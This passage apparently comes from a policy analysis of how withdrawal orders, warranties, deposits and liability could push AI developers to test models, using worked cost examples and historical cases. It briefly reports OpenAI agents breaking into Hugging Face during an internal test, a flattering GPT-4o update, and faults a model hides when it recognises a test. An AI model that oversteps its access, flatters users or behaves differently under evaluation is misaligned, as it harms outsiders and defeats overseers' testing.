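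The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer products that more specific laws don't. A manufacturer that finds its product dangerous must act at once, warn consumers and tell the authorities. In a recall, it must normally let the consumer choose from at least two of three remedies, which are repair, replacement and refund. If it doesn't complete a repair or replacement within a reasonable time, the consumer can demand a refund. The regulation clearly covers a toy with a chatbot inside, but it is less certain whether it covers a chatbot sold as an online service.

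### What an order is worth

In the shared example, suppose a flawed release has a 25% chance of leading to a withdrawal order, which takes the model off the market for four weeks and costs the developer $30 million a week. The expected private cost (E) is:

0.25 × 4 × $30 million = $30 million

The developer then spends $8.8 million on extra testing, compared with $11.6 million for the respin, and the remaining chance of a flaw is 33%. If each withdrawal costs $120 million, extra testing is worth its cost once the chance of a withdrawal order exceeds about 10%.

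Small changes in the design of a withdrawal order have large effects. Unless stated otherwise, the rows below assume that a flawed release has a 25% chance of being ordered withdrawn and a sound release has no chance.

| Design of the order | E | Extra testing (v*) | Remaining chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks off the market | $30m | $8.8m | 33% |
| Nineteen days, as in June 2026 | $20.4m | $4.9m | 49% |
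| One day, until the developer has a patch | $1.1m | $0 | 80% |
| Four weeks, but an older model keeps half the sales | $15m | $1.8m | 67% |
| Four weeks, plus refunds of $10m a week | $40m | $11.6m | 25% |
| Four weeks, but sound models also face a 10% chance | $18m | $3.6m | 56% |
| Four weeks, with the same chance for flawed and sound models | $0 | $0 | 80% |

In the last row, the developer expects to lose $30 million however carefully it tests. This can happen if a government issues orders for political reasons or by a standard nobody can read.

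### Designing a withdrawal power

Lawmakers first have to decide who may issue the order. An agency with technical staff can act within hours, while a court takes longer but can better resist political pressure. The law could let the agency suspend a model for up to a week and require a judge's approval for any longer suspension. A mistaken emergency order would then cost the developer in the shared example at most $30 million.

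Longer orders could require more proof. One credible, repeatable report might justify the first week, if the agency immediately shared it with the developer so that work on a fix could begin. To extend the order, the agency would need a second team to reproduce the fault and rate it severe enough on a published scale. The agency should also run the same test on other models on sale, because if they can do equally dangerous things, withdrawing one mainly moves its customers to the others.

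Without a minimum period off the market, a developer could patch the model quickly and lose little from the order. But if the period is long, the developer gains nothing by finishing the repair early, and customers lose a product that is already safe. Two weeks would be a reasonable compromise, with the model staying off the market after that until it passes the new tests. If every withdrawal ended after exactly two weeks, E would be $15 million, barely enough to lead to any extra testing. The incentive to test more would come mainly from the risk that a repair would take longer.

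Some customers can't easily stop using a model. In June 2026 the research firm Gartner advised businesses to list every process that relied on the withdrawn models, deal with the most critical and autonomous ones first, and pause work that couldn't tolerate a weaker replacement. Anthropic's models had been on sale for only three days, so an order a year after launch would probably cause far more disruption. Consumers can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that it soon restored the model for paying subscribers.

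A law could require developers to keep an older, tested model ready as a fallback. This protects customers but, as the table shows, also protects the developer's sales. Regulators could preserve the incentive by making the developer provide the fallback at cost during the withdrawal. They could also let hospitals and other essential users keep running the withdrawn model under closer supervision if switching it off would be more dangerous than the fault.

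Refunds move some of the customer's loss back to the developer. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026), a brief that relied on incomplete evidence, reports that after the June order Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June. The law could instead require automatic refunds for every day without the model, so that customers wouldn't have to notice a deadline or cancel their accounts.

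Finally, someone other than the developer should verify the fix. The examiner should try variations of the original fault, rerun the older safety tests and, as in any approval test, limit how often the model may wrongly refuse requests. Anthropic's 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it can't replace these wider tests.

### Models that nobody can recall

Withdrawal orders don't work for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because the developer can't recall the copies. In March 2023, someone leaked the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people kept sharing copies through file-sharing networks.

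An order could still stop the developer from offering further downloads, but if it gives the model away, it would lose revenue only from its own hosted version or paid support. A withdrawal power therefore puts much less pressure on open-weight developers, even though their mistakes are harder to undo.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The strongest chokepoint is the decision to publish the parameters. A law could require independent testing before publication, or require the developer to offer the model only as a hosted service for its first six months. A withdrawal order would still work during those months, and outsiders could look for faults the developer had missed.

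After an open-weight model is published, governments could order model-sharing sites to remove its files and large cloud companies to stop running it for customers. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so this would cut off many ordinary users. It would do much less to stop a well-funded criminal group or a foreign government, which could run a saved copy on its own machines. Most of the cost would also fall on the sites and cloud companies, which didn't decide how much testing the model got. The law would have to make the developer pay directly for a serious fault, or take a deposit before publication, to give it a reason to test.

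## Warranties and forfeitable deposits

Customers and lawmakers can ask a developer to commit money before it releases a model, while it still has time to test more. Under a warranty, the developer promises to pay its customers or remedy the problem if the model falls short. With a forfeitable deposit, the developer pays in advance and loses the money if someone finds a defined fault. A deposit can cover an open-weight model because the money can be collected without recalling any copies.

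### How a contract divides the cost

An express warranty is a promise the seller makes in words, for example that a service will be available 99.9% of the time. The law can also add promises, called implied warranties. Under US sales law, a business that sells goods promises that they are fit for ordinary use unless the contract cancels that promise. Lawyers dispute whether this rule covers software that customers use over the internet. Developers usually remove the doubt by selling their models "as is", which cancels the implied promises.

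If the seller breaks a promise, a liability cap may limit what it pays, often to the customer's fees for the past year. Many cloud companies also give service credits after an outage, typically 10% or more off the month's bill. These credits depend on whether the service was running, so a customer who received wrong answers all month would get nothing. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims, and either the developer or the customer can give one to the other.

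### What developers promise now

Businesses that buy access to a leading model get little protection if it works badly. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026 with the services agreement OpenAI published in May 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about how the model works | None | It will match its documentation in all material respects |
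| Most the developer will pay | Fees from the past 12 months | Fees from the past 12 months |
| Exceptions to that cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
| Claims the customer must cover | Those over data it supplies or its breaches of the usage rules | Those over its own applications and content or its breaches of the agreement |

OpenAI replaced its agreement in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), an independent service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The exceptions to the cap stayed the same, and ConductAtlas has found similar clauses on 281 platforms.

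A cap of one year's fees can be large. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average. For such a customer, the cap would be less of an obstacle than showing that Anthropic owed it anything, because the contract contains no promise about quality.

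Anthropic also requires customers to arbitrate disputes individually, so a small claim is hardly worth pursuing. If Anthropic suspends a model because the law forbids it to provide the service, it owes nothing for the disruption, so customers would bear their own losses in another withdrawal like the one in June.

Indemnities from customers can move costs away from the developer. If a company builds a medical assistant on OpenAI's model and a patient sues OpenAI over the assistant, the company may have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and damages. The Future of Life Institute objects that these customers have little ability to test the underlying model, and its model legislation would void such indemnities.

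Developers take a similar approach to agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf. But Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reported in September that Anthropic had warned investors its liability caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over agents' actions.

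### Copyright, where customers got more

Developers do accept open-ended risk for one kind of fault. If a copyright owner sues a paying customer over Anthropic's training data or a model's output, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any judgment. The liability cap doesn't apply. OpenAI offers business customers similar protection, and Google Cloud covers claims about training data and output. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI announced such protection in the autumn of 2023, when business customers were worried about lawsuits. Anthropic soon followed, as Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes.

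The promises have exceptions. OpenAI won't pay if the customer ignored its filters or safety features, changed the output, or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. It also excludes beta and preview services from every indemnity, and Google Cloud covers only generally available versions of its listed models. A developer could therefore avoid these obligations by calling a release a preview while it is new, which is when customers know least about its faults.

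Anthropic's public share filing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* of 26 October 2026, discloses indemnities that set no cap on the company's liability, according to Sellers. These may be only the copyright promises in its standard terms, or they may include broader ones that large customers negotiated.

This is decent evidence that developers will take on a risk when enough customers care about it and rivals offer the same protection. But the promise has probably been cheap to keep, since copyright owners have mostly sued developers rather than their customers. A promise to pay whenever an agent deletes a customer's database could cost far more, and no developer includes one in its standard terms.

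### A warranty on the testing

A general promise that a model is safe would lead to endless argument. A customer could ask for something narrower:

- The developer names the tests, the model version, the safeguards and the pass marks, and promises that it ran the tests before release and the model passed.
- It promises that the model will also pass if an independent tester repeats the tests during the next 12 months.
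- It pays each customer a fixed sum if either promise proves false, and this payment falls outside the ordinary liability cap.
- An auditor whom the customers choose may inspect the raw results.
- Any material change to the model requires new tests, and the developer can't weaken the warranty while it runs.

The last condition matters because Anthropic can currently change its standard terms on 30 days' notice.

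Parts of this already exist for data security. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI gives customers an independent auditor's report on its security once a year if they ask. If it breaks its security promises, it also accepts liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, up to the agreement's overall liability cap. Customers could ask for the same terms for safety tests.

The fixed sum saves customers from having to prove what a flaw cost them, but US courts enforce it if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, and not if it is a penalty. A bank might justify $1 million for replacing a model and rechecking its work, but it couldn't justify $5 billion on the grounds that the flaw might hurt third parties.

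Many small payments can add up. Suppose 40 customers each have a $1 million warranty, one failed repeat test triggers all of them, and half of flawed releases fail it. The expected private cost (E) is then 40 × $1 million × 0.5 = $20 million, which leads to $4.7 million of extra testing in the shared example. If each customer had to prove the failure separately, most probably wouldn't bother, and E could easily fall below the $12.5 million threshold.

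The tests named in the warranty limit what it can do. A developer that runs every named test honestly owes nothing for a flaw that none of them covers, so it will prefer a short, easy list. Few customers know enough about AI testing to write a good list on their own. Weil and Arnold argue that outside evaluations and more transparency would help companies divide liability efficiently by contract.

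### Who could insist on one

Most customers click to accept the standard terms. Even a very large customer may have limited bargaining power. McEachran reports that two customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but none provided more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026.

Amazon and Google are better placed to demand a warranty, since 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through their cloud services in those nine months. They could pass the warranty's benefits on to thousands of smaller businesses. However, both own shares in Anthropic and profit from selling its models, so they have reasons not to demand too much.

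Governments can set their own contract terms. A US executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. If a developer breaks those requirements and doesn't correct the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the developer the cost of removing the model. But the standard is open to political dispute and has little to do with safety testing. Because the developer gets time to fix a violation, a quick patch may also be enough to avoid these penalties.

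The EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in 2025, come closer on testing. They require suppliers to document how the system works and manage its risks, and they let the buyer audit them. But the clauses are voluntary and leave liability to the rest of the contract, so the buyer has to specify there what the supplier pays for a breach. A government could get most of a verification warranty by combining the European audit with a payment like the American one.

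Insurers can also cover an AI company's performance guarantees. Under Munich Re's scheme, the company guarantees its customers, for example, a maximum error rate. If the model fails to meet the guarantee, the company compensates the customers and Munich Re repays the company. The Canadian company Armilla launched a similar warranty in 2023 and tests each model before covering it. It later offered cover for chatbot mistakes and gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

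An insurer's test puts some pressure on a seller, which can't advertise the warranty if its product doesn't pass. These schemes work best for a narrow task that a model does thousands of times, because anyone can count the errors. They suit a rare, dangerous fault in a general-purpose model much less well, and specialist insurers couldn't cover a very large loss.

### People outside the contract

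Weil and Arnold would give developers and customers wide freedom to divide liability between themselves, but not liability for harm to third parties, who have no contract to negotiate. If a criminal uses an AI model to steal someone's identity, the victim never agreed to the model's price or terms. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test, so a warranty to paying customers would not have covered the damage.

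A contract can let outsiders claim under it, but customers would have to pay for that through higher prices, and few will pay much to protect strangers. A warranty is therefore best at encouraging tests for faults that customers notice, such as unreliable code, and does little to prevent a model from helping someone else attack a power grid.

### Money lodged before release

A deposit set by law can cover those faults because the sum doesn't have to match a customer's loss. The rule against contractual penalties doesn't apply to it, but the US Constitution forbids fines that are grossly out of proportion to the offence.

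The idea comes from environmental policy, where Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed a flexible assurance bond in 1990 for projects whose damage is hard to predict. Before starting, a company would deposit enough to cover the largest damage that experts currently thought possible. It would get the money back, with interest, as it showed that the damage hadn't happened or would be smaller than feared. If damage occurred, the money would pay for repairs and compensation. The company would have to produce the evidence, so it would gain by researching its own risks.

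Copying that formula for AI would be expensive. The worst case in the shared example is $5 billion of harm. If money is worth 10% a year to the developer and the deposit earns 4%, tying up $5 billion costs $300 million a year even if nothing goes wrong. The deposit can be much smaller if the developer loses it for the flaw itself. A flaw has a 1% chance of causing the disaster, so its expected harm is $50 million, and a deposit of that size costs $3 million a year. This smaller deposit deters in the way Shavell described, but it wouldn't compensate victims, who would still depend on liability and insurance.

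The evidence required for a refund also has to change. A mining company can show an inspector a replanted hillside, but no developer can prove that its model has no serious faults. The deposit would therefore have to be refunded after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless someone had found a serious fault. The period could be longer for an open-weight model because people will keep using the original copies.

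### What mines and wells show about the sums

The United States has required coal companies to post reclamation bonds since 1977. The bond must guarantee enough money for the government to restore the land if the company doesn't, and the government releases it in stages as the company does the work. Similar rules apply to other mines and to oil wells.

The deposits have often been too small. The owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992 and left polluted water running into a river. The state held a bond of a few million dollars, and the clean-up has cost more than $150 million. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that bonds for oil and gas wells on federal land averaged about $2,100 per well. Restoring a site costs about $20,000 to $145,000, and about 84% of the bonds wouldn't have covered even the lower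 figure. One reason was that the government kept the minimum bond for a lease at $10,000 from 1960 until 2024.

States let financially strong coal companies "self-bond", which meant promising to pay from their own funds instead of providing outside money. Three of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding. They later replaced most of their self-bonds, but a self-bond gives no protection if the company doesn't survive to pay it.

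Bonds can change behaviour when companies actually have to post them. In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond, which is the compulsory insurance in Boomhower's study of drilling. Some companies with poor environmental records left the industry, and those that stayed abandoned fewer wells without plugging them.

An AI law should therefore require developers to post cash or a guarantee from an independent company, with the amount reviewed every year. A surety bond would be cheaper than cash. A surety company guarantees payment for a yearly fee, often 1% to 3% of the sum for a financially strong customer. Unlike an ordinary insurance customer, the developer must repay anything the surety company pays out, so it still bears the loss as long as it is solvent.

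### How the two compare in the shared example

Suppose customers hold ordinary warranties worth at most $20 million in total and can prove a breach after one flawed release in five. The developer's expected loss per flawed release, E, is then at most $4 million, so it does no extra testing. A $50 million deposit that the developer loses after 80% of flawed releases raises E to $40 million, the same as for the respin.

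| Arrangement | Amount lost | Chance of losing it after a flawed release | E | Extra testing (v*) | Remaining chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped warranty | $20m | 20% | $4m | $0 | 80% |
| Deposit | $50m | 80% | $40m | $11.6m | 25% |
| Deposit, with 5% of sound releases also penalised | $50m | 80% | $37.5m | $11.0m | 27% |
| Deposit, with half of flaws found | $50m | 50% | $25m | $6.9m | 40% |
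| Deposit, with about a fifth of flaws found | $50m | 22% | $11m | $0 | 80% |
| Deposit, with only 30% of it at stake | $15m | 80% | $12m | $0 | 80% |

The last row shows that if a severity scale makes most faults cost the developer less than a third of its deposit, even a large-looking deposit will produce no extra testing. Either the full $50 million has to be at stake for the flaws that lawmakers most want to prevent, or the deposit has to be larger.

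A developer could also volunteer a deposit to show confidence in its testing. A developer whose release has a 25% chance of being flawed expects to lose $10 million, while one that has done no extra testing expects to lose $32 million. Buyers could reasonably trust the first developer more if the second refused to match its deposit.

### What the 80% assumes

A developer loses its deposit only if someone finds the flaw, a second team reproduces it, and a panel agrees that it is serious enough, all before the deposit is returned. If these steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, each must succeed about 93% of the time for developers to lose their deposits after 80% of flawed releases. Nobody has measured how often this would happen for AI releases, and 80% is probably optimistic for faults that appear rarely or that a model hides when it recognises a test.

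The average can also hide differences between flaws. Suppose outsiders find 80% of easily triggered flaws but only 10% of deeply hidden ones. For the hidden flaws, E is only $5 million with the $50 million deposit, which isn't enough to justify any extra testing. The developer would concentrate on flaws that outsiders are likely to find, and the deposit would do least to reduce those that only its own staff could discover.

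Lawmakers could make faults more likely to be found by paying the people who find them from the forfeited money. A 10% share would be $5 million, enough to support a professional team for a year or more. The rest should go to a fund for victims, since a regulator that kept the money would gain by declaring faults.

A reward smaller than the deposit gives the developer and the finder a reason to hide the flaw. If the finder reports it, the developer loses $50 million and the finder gains only $5 million, so a secret payment between those amounts would leave both better off. The law would have to ban such deals, with a penalty well above the deposit, and let other people keep searching the same model. A developer that paid one finder to stay silent could then still lose its deposit if another reported the flaw.

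## Side effects on developers, users and safety

Any charge large enough to make developers test more also gives them a reason to look for other ways to save money. They might hide faults, for example by paying someone to keep quiet about a flaw when that is a cheaper way to protect their deposit than testing. They might also test only for what the rule covers, release models less often, keep their best models for themselves, or drop useful products. Some of these responses would cancel part of the safety gain.

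### Hidden faults and missing reports

Reporting a fault gives regulators and claimants evidence against the developer. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA kept reports of problems with about 100 types of medical device in a database that it never made public. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) compared these reports with the agency's public ones and found that public access to such reports had a significant effect on the likelihood of lawsuits.

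Studying a risk carefully can also count against a company. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi, 2012) describes a jury that imposed $250 million in punitive damages on Chrysler, which had analysed the risk from a minivan door latch and decided against a change that would have cost $100,000 for new tooling and $0.50 per vehicle. An appeals court later threw out the award. In an experiment, mock jurors punished a company for a similar analysis, even though the analysis followed the federal safety agency's method.

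The threat of lawsuits doesn't necessarily make companies admit faults. According to Rodriguez's *Tort Reform & GARA*, Beech Aircraft took more than 25 years to acknowledge a tail defect in its V-tail Bonanza, at a time when people could sue over an aircraft of any age.

AI developers may be withholding reports too. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Uncertainty about what the law covers may partly explain this, so these cases don't prove that OpenAI feared a penalty.

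Liability is probably the strongest reason for secrecy, because one document can support many expensive claims. Ramakrishnan thinks no change to liability rules could adequately solve this problem. A separate reporting system might help. CSIS wants to model its proposed AI incident database on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots report to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally doesn't fine pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

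*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies anonymity as one of seven design choices for such systems. Anonymity would protect a frontier developer less than it protects a pilot, because there are so few frontier developers that the details of an incident would often reveal which one was responsible. Charging developers less for faults they report themselves is more promising, but it weakens their incentive to test.

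In the shared example, the full charge is $50 million and outsiders find 80% of flaws, so the expected private cost (E) is $40 million. Suppose the developer finds half of its flaws first and pays $20 million for each one it reports. It will report them, since hiding one would cost $40 million on average. But the lower charge reduces E to $30 million, which cuts spending on extra testing from $11.6 million to $8.8 million and raises the chance of a flaw from 25% to 33%. Complete immunity for reported flaws would raise that chance to 50%.

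Lawmakers could restore E to $40 million by raising the full charge to about $67 million and keeping the reduced charge at 40% of it. The protection should apply only to penalties, because otherwise victims would receive less compensation when a developer is honest.

### Testing only for what the rule covers

A charge rewards a developer for avoiding the trigger, which may not make the model safer. Suppose a release has a 40% chance of a fault that the trigger covers and a separate 40% chance of one that it doesn't. The developer's staff can do $20 million of testing. If they divide it equally, each chance falls to 15%. If they spend it all on the covered fault, that chance falls to 5%, but the other stays at 40%. The release then has more faults on average than it would without the charge.

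This result assumes that the developer can't or won't hire more testers. It is most likely under warranties and approval gates with a published list of tests. It is less likely under strict liability, because the developer pays for any harm, including harm from a fault that nobody thought to list.

Evidence from medical devices is somewhat reassuring. Galasso and Luo found that devices introduced after major lawsuits had fewer and less severe reported problems than earlier ones. Some of this difference could come from changes in what companies reported, but the companies facing lawsuits also seemed to put more resources into safety technology, which suggests that the devices did become safer.

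Besides keeping test questions secret, examiners could publish the types of fault they look for and test a few randomly chosen abilities outside the usual list. But surprise tests make it harder for an honest developer to prepare.

### Fewer and larger releases

If every release carries the same charge, a developer can save money by combining several small updates into one large one. Chip designers similarly save up corrections for a single new version.

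Suppose the developer in the shared example can split its release into four steps. Each step has a 33% chance of a flaw before extra testing, so the chance that at least one is flawed is still 80%.

| Release plan | Charge for each flawed release | Extra testing per release | Total testing and expected charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large release | $40m | $11.6m | $21.6m |
| Four small releases, same charge | $40m | $2.8m | $51.3m |
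| Four small releases, smaller charge | $10m | $0 | $13.3m |

If every release carries the same charge, the developer saves almost $30 million by releasing everything at once. Users then get all the changes together, and the developer has more trouble working out which one caused a fault. OpenAI was able to reverse its flattering GPT-4o update within days partly because the previous version was so similar. Nobody has measured how much a charge would lead AI developers to combine releases.

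Approval gates are the most exposed to delay because each release has to wait for the examiner. The examiner can reduce the delay by approving a plan for minor updates in advance. For other rules, lawmakers could charge less for releases that reach fewer people or change less.

A discount for staged release would also help. Suppose a developer first offers its model to 5% of customers and pays only $2 million for a flaw that turns up then. If this stage reveals half the flaws and the developer fixes them, E is $21 million and the developer spends $5.2 million on extra testing. The chance of a flaw at full release is 24%, which is slightly lower than without the stage, even though the developer does less than half as much testing.

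The risk falls on the first customers, who face a 48% chance of a flaw. The law should therefore require their informed consent. It should also limit how long a stage lasts, because otherwise a developer could call its main product a preview for years. The discount shouldn't apply to faults that one person could use to cause mass harm.

### Models kept inside the company

A developer can avoid a charge on releases by using a model only for its own research and programming. In the shared example, the charge and the extra testing together cost $21.6 million, so the developer would withhold a model permanently only if selling it would earn less than that. Most frontier models earn far more, so developers are more likely to use them internally for longer while they test them or wait for approval.

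An unreleased model can harm outsiders. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) discusses the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later. Arnold and Llerena want stronger duties to share information about such incidents.

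Warranties don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and most approval gates, deposits and withdrawal orders wouldn't either. Strict liability can cover them if the law applies from the start of training, as in the Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill. Ball suggests regulating frontier companies as a whole, including their internal models.

A law could apply the charge when a model first gets broad internal use, for instance when it can act on the internet or when more than 100 employees rely on it. Examiners would then need to see some of the company's most secret research, which would increase the risk of leaks and slow experiments. To avoid discouraging dangerous tests, lawmakers could exempt those run in an isolated environment that an outside expert has checked, while still requiring the developer to compensate anyone harmed.

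### Useful products that never reach customers

A developer will cancel a release that would cost more in testing and expected charges than it would earn. Slow drug approvals have delayed useful medicines, and businesses may avoid AI that insurers won't cover. Liability can have similar effects, but studies disagree about how common they are.

Liability for one product can disrupt the supply of others, as happened with medical implants. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products began to fail, and many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Similar lawsuits followed over silicone breast implants. Other suppliers then stopped selling materials to implant makers, including makers of unrelated devices such as heart valves.

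*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared US patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices, and the fall grew as more suppliers left. FDA approvals also fell. The polymer suppliers patented no less than before, because implants were a small part of their business.

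In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that didn't design or make the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. Their estimate doesn't subtract the value of any injuries that patients avoided.

A developer of a general-purpose AI model could respond as the polymer suppliers did. If hospitals provided 1% of its revenue and half of its expected damages, it might ban medical uses. Strict liability and insurance requirements are the most likely to cause this problem. But exempting the developer, as Congress exempted the suppliers, would remove its reason to test. The Future of Life Institute argues that only the developer has access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is safe. DuPont had much less control over the safety of a finished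 implant.

It would make more sense to exempt a company that only rents out computers, and to make the developer and the business using its model each pay for the faults they control. But victims might then have to sue both and wait while the companies blame each other.

Galasso and Luo's 2024 research found a smaller and more temporary effect. They studied 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020, including 16 that faced major groups of lawsuits. Those 16 introduced about 40% fewer new products in the affected categories while the lawsuits lasted. This was typically about seven years, which would be a very long time in AI. Introductions then recovered, and the companies didn't slow down in other categories or file fewer patents.

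Other research has found that liability can increase innovation. In 1993, Viscusi and the economist Michael Moore compared large US manufacturers and found that average levels of liability costs were associated with 15% more research spending relative to sales, while very high levels were associated with less. This is a correlation, and companies that do more research may face more lawsuits because their products are new. In a 2017 study, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors became less interested in buying safer devices.

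### Vaccines before and after 1986

Liability can threaten products that already exist, as it did with childhood vaccines in the United States in the 1980s. Between 1980 and 1984, lawsuits against three makers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine rose from 4 to 73. The average claim rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million, according to *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023). By 1986 the country had only two makers of this vaccine, one of polio vaccine, and one of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Production costs and the small size of the market also drove companies out. Manning (1996) estimated that about 1 million fewer children were properly immunised by 1985 because of the change in liability.

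Congress responded with a compensation programme, funded by a tax on each dose, and protected manufacturers from most lawsuits. The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) described this as an exchange. The drug-industry publication Pink Sheet reported that the manufacturer Lederle had cut its price for the whooping cough vaccine from $11.40 a dose in 1986 to $5.41, and attributed the cut to the fall in lawsuits. The $4.56 tax offset about three quarters of the saving.

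Kim and colleagues compared vaccines covered by the law with others between 1980 and 1995. Production of each covered vaccine rose by about 4 million doses a year relative to the rest, but the number of clinical trials did not clearly change. When Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, began paying for certain other vaccines, production rose by as much as 20 million doses a year and companies ran about three more trials. Protection from lawsuits seems to have helped keep existing vaccines available, while guaranteed customers did more to encourage new ones.

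The vaccine tax is a weak forcing function because, like a flat insurance premium, it doesn't depend on how carefully a company tests. Two makers of the same vaccine pay the same tax per dose. A similar scheme for AI would compensate victims and keep products on sale, but regulators would have to pressure developers to test.

### Light aircraft before and after 1994

The US light aircraft industry nearly collapsed before Congress limited its liability. GAO's *General Aviation* (2001) reports that manufacturers shipped 18,000 aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Over roughly the same period, their annual liability costs rose from $24 million to more than $200 million. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986, and its chief executive blamed lawsuits alone.

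Many of these costs had little to do with poor design. Rodriguez describes a Beech study of 203 crashes over four years. Federal investigators had attributed none of them to a design or manufacturing defect, but Beech still spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. A cost that falls on good and bad designs alike gives a manufacturer little reason to improve them. False alarms weaken a charge on AI releases in the same way.

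The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most claims against the manufacturer once an aircraft was 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, and by 2000 the industry's shipments had tripled to 2,816, though this was still only 16% of their 1978 level. Experts GAO consulted rated the law the most important cause of the recovery, but also credited a strong economy and new ways to share ownership of business aircraft. The average price of a piston-engined aircraft rose by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999, which makes it hard to believe claims that lawsuits had added $70,000 to $100,000 to the price of each new aircraft.

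The law also affected pilots. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) examined what happened when aircraft turned 18 years old and their owners could no longer sue the manufacturer. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, mostly because owners flew somewhat less and differently, according to a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013). In a 2008 version of the paper, they also found that pilots of these aircraft were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

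This is good evidence that compensation can make users less careful. It doesn't show that manufacturers' liability makes products more dangerous overall, because the aircraft were already built and their designs couldn't be changed in response. Similarly, a business that expects an AI developer to pay for every mistake may supervise its agents less closely. A court could reduce the damages when the customer was careless, but this would make trials longer.

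### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different outcomes. Patents, new products, production and accidents can move in different directions after the same change in the law. The effects also depend on the amount and form of liability. Moderate costs seem to encourage research when a company can reduce them by making its product safer. Large, sudden and unpredictable costs are more likely to drive a company out of the market, especially if the dangerous product provides little of its revenue.

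The evidence on safety also conflicts. Galasso and Luo found safer devices after lawsuits, while Viscusi cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that links limits on liability to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. Rubin and Shepherd compared whole states, so their result includes changes in users' behaviour and in the supply of safety products such as medicines. It is weaker evidence on whether a particular manufacturer tests more carefully.

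For AI, this evidence favours a charge with a known maximum and a clear trigger over one that depends on an unpredictable jury award. However, a maximum leaves victims or taxpayers to pay for any losses above it.

### Which companies can afford the charge

The charge and extra testing together cost $21.6 million, which is about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 but 43% of a full year's revenue for a start-up that brings in $50 million a year. Deposits, insurance and long approvals are especially hard on small companies, because they have to pay or wait before they can earn anything from the model.

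Liability can put large or older companies at a disadvantage. A small company may go bankrupt before paying for all the harm it causes, as Vitek did, and claimants may then pursue a rich supplier. Established aircraft manufacturers had thousands of products in use that could lead to claims, whereas a new competitor had none. A rule could therefore protect large developers from competition or put them at a disadvantage, depending on when payment is due and who can avoid it.

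Many proposals exempt smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would divide developers into three categories. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that any developer training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

A fixed computing threshold can become both too broad and too narrow. Ball points out that ordinary models may eventually exceed it as the frontier advances, so the rule would cover small companies that can't afford to comply. But Ball also estimates that algorithms improve by around 400% a year, so a model trained a year later might reach the same ability with a quarter or a fifth of the computing power and escape the rule.

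A threshold also gives a developer a reason to stay just below it. Lawmakers could phase in the charge and review the threshold every year, but the main problem with any exemption would remain, since a small company can release a dangerous model. They could instead require every developer of a model with certain dangerous abilities to test it, and subsidize the tests for small companies. The subsidy would use public money, and someone would first have to measure those abilities.

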